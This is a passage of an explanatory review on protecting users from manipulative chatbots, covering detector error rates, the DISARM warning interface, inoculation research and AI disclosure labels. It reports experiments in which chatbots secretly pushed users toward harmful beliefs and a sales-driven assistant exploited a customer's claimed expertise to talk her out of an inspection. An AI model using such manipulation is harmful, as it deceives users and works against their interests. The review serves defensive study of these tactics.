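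These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. Precision would fall further if exploitation were rarer. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 replies.

| Exploitative replies | Caught | Other replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 611 | 323 | 65% |
| 100 | 67 | 352 | 16% |
| 10 | 7 | 355 | 2% |

In the last row, a reviewer would read about 50 harmless replies for every exploitative one. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

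A false alarm wastes a minute if the flag sends the reply to a human reviewer. But if the flag blocks the reply, customers may lose honest comfort, because the detector probably mistakes some kind remarks about money or distress for exploitation. Jiang and colleagues suggest a lower flagging threshold for customers who disclose such problems, which would catch more exploitation but also put more of these kind replies at risk of being blocked.

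A warning to the user falls somewhere between these two. But false warnings become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If the detector wrongly flags 3.6% of honest replies, and its errors are independent, about 22% of honest conversations with seven replies would contain at least one false warning.

### Showing users the tactics

DISARM, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, shows what warnings could achieve with a near-perfect detector. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice says that the chatbot may be manipulative. Small tags under its replies then label the pressure in each one as emotional, cognitive or social. Opening a tagged reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary keeps count over the whole conversation.

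This design followed interviews with 12 people who had tried an earlier version. They liked the tags but mostly ignored a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat.

In the main experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as managing their money. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful belief, and 238 of them had DISARM. Those without it moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

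People with DISARM also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and were less confident that it had good intentions (3.51 versus 5.02). Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics or reliability. Recognising manipulation is partly separate from refusing to follow it, and a warning may help more with recognition than with refusal.

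Of the 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent to the chatbot, 40.5% contained no resistance and only 4.6% challenged its motives. The count seems to include everyone's opening messages, so some of that compliance came before the first notice. People argued with what the chatbot said about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who went along with it more often also moved further towards its goal, but they may simply have been easier to persuade.

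Several features of the experiment probably contributed to the large reduction in belief change. Detecting tactics from the text had failed, so the interface took its tags from the chatbot's plan, in which the model chose a tactic before writing each reply. No deployed system would give a browser extension its plan. The interface also revealed the hidden incentive, so users learned which way the chatbot was pushing as well as how. Revealing the incentive may have helped more than naming the tactics, but the researchers didn't test the two separately. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible after a warning.

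The study's biggest gap is that every participant met a manipulative chatbot. Rejecting its advice was always right, so a warning that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that improved their judgement. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but the belief that they have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had DISARM, which suggests some wider suspicion. Giving some participants an honest chatbot, with an occasional mistaken warning, would show how much good advice the interface leads people to reject.

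Warnings can also fail to protect people from biased advice. In experiments by Daylian Cain, Sunita Sah and colleagues, advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, but people sometimes still gave the biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### Teaching people the techniques

A live warning needs a detector, but people can also learn to recognise tactics themselves. Psychological inoculation warns people about a form of manipulation and shows them a weakened example so that they recognise it later. Some versions prepare people for a particular false claim, such as one about vaccines. Technique-based inoculation teaches listeners the method behind many false claims, so it helps protect them against a mechanism of manipulation.

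The best-known test is by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), who made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. In a field study with 22,632 people, showing videos as YouTube advertisements also improved recognition, but by only about 5 percentage points.

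The main objection to training people to spot manipulation is that it may make them more suspicious without making them more discerning. Suppose that before training, people label 60 of 100 manipulative messages and 20 of 100 honest ones as manipulative. After training, those figures rise to 75 and 35. A study that counted only the manipulative messages would report a 15-point improvement, even though people also mislabel 15 more honest messages.

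Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. This objection is weaker for the videos, because Roozenbeek and colleagues also tested people on neutral posts. Almog Simchon and colleagues later pooled 33 inoculation experiments and found that discernment improved without a general increase in suspicion.

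It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to chatbots. The videos cover scapegoating and emotional language, which a chatbot might use, but they don't cover flattery or cherry-picking. A chatbot can also change tactics as soon as a user objects to one, whereas a social media post is the same for everyone and doesn't change while someone reads it.

DISARM comes closer to inoculation against chatbot manipulation, but its labels stayed on throughout the conversation, so participants never had to spot a tactic by themselves. To test whether participants learned anything that transfers, researchers could have them talk to a second chatbot about a different subject with the interface switched off.

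### AI labels and AI literacy

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is much simpler than identifying its tactics, and New York's law on companion chatbots requires this disclosure. Disclosure seems to do little against persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, with a label telling some of them that an AI had written the text. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far the argument moved their opinions. Cheng and colleagues found the same for sycophantic replies.

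This isn't surprising, because the label gives people no reason to doubt a particular argument. A voter can know she is talking to a machine and still have no idea that it is hiding evidence against a policy. The label may still prevent a different deception, in which a companion app lets a lonely user believe a person is writing to him.

General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to offer much protection. More than half of the participants in the DISARM experiment used AI daily or almost daily, and on average they rated their understanding of what it can and can't do at 4.08 out of 5. Those without the interface still moved 15 points towards the harmful belief. The experiment doesn't show whether more knowledgeable participants moved less, and people may overrate their own understanding.

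A manipulative assistant can even exploit a user's knowledge. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a sales goal led models to exploit customers' claims to understand a subject more than their admissions of ignorance. For example, an assistant can tell someone who knows about cars that a buyer with her experience doesn't need an independent inspection. A course on how language models work wouldn't necessarily help her notice that the assistant has offered a compliment in place of a mechanic's report.
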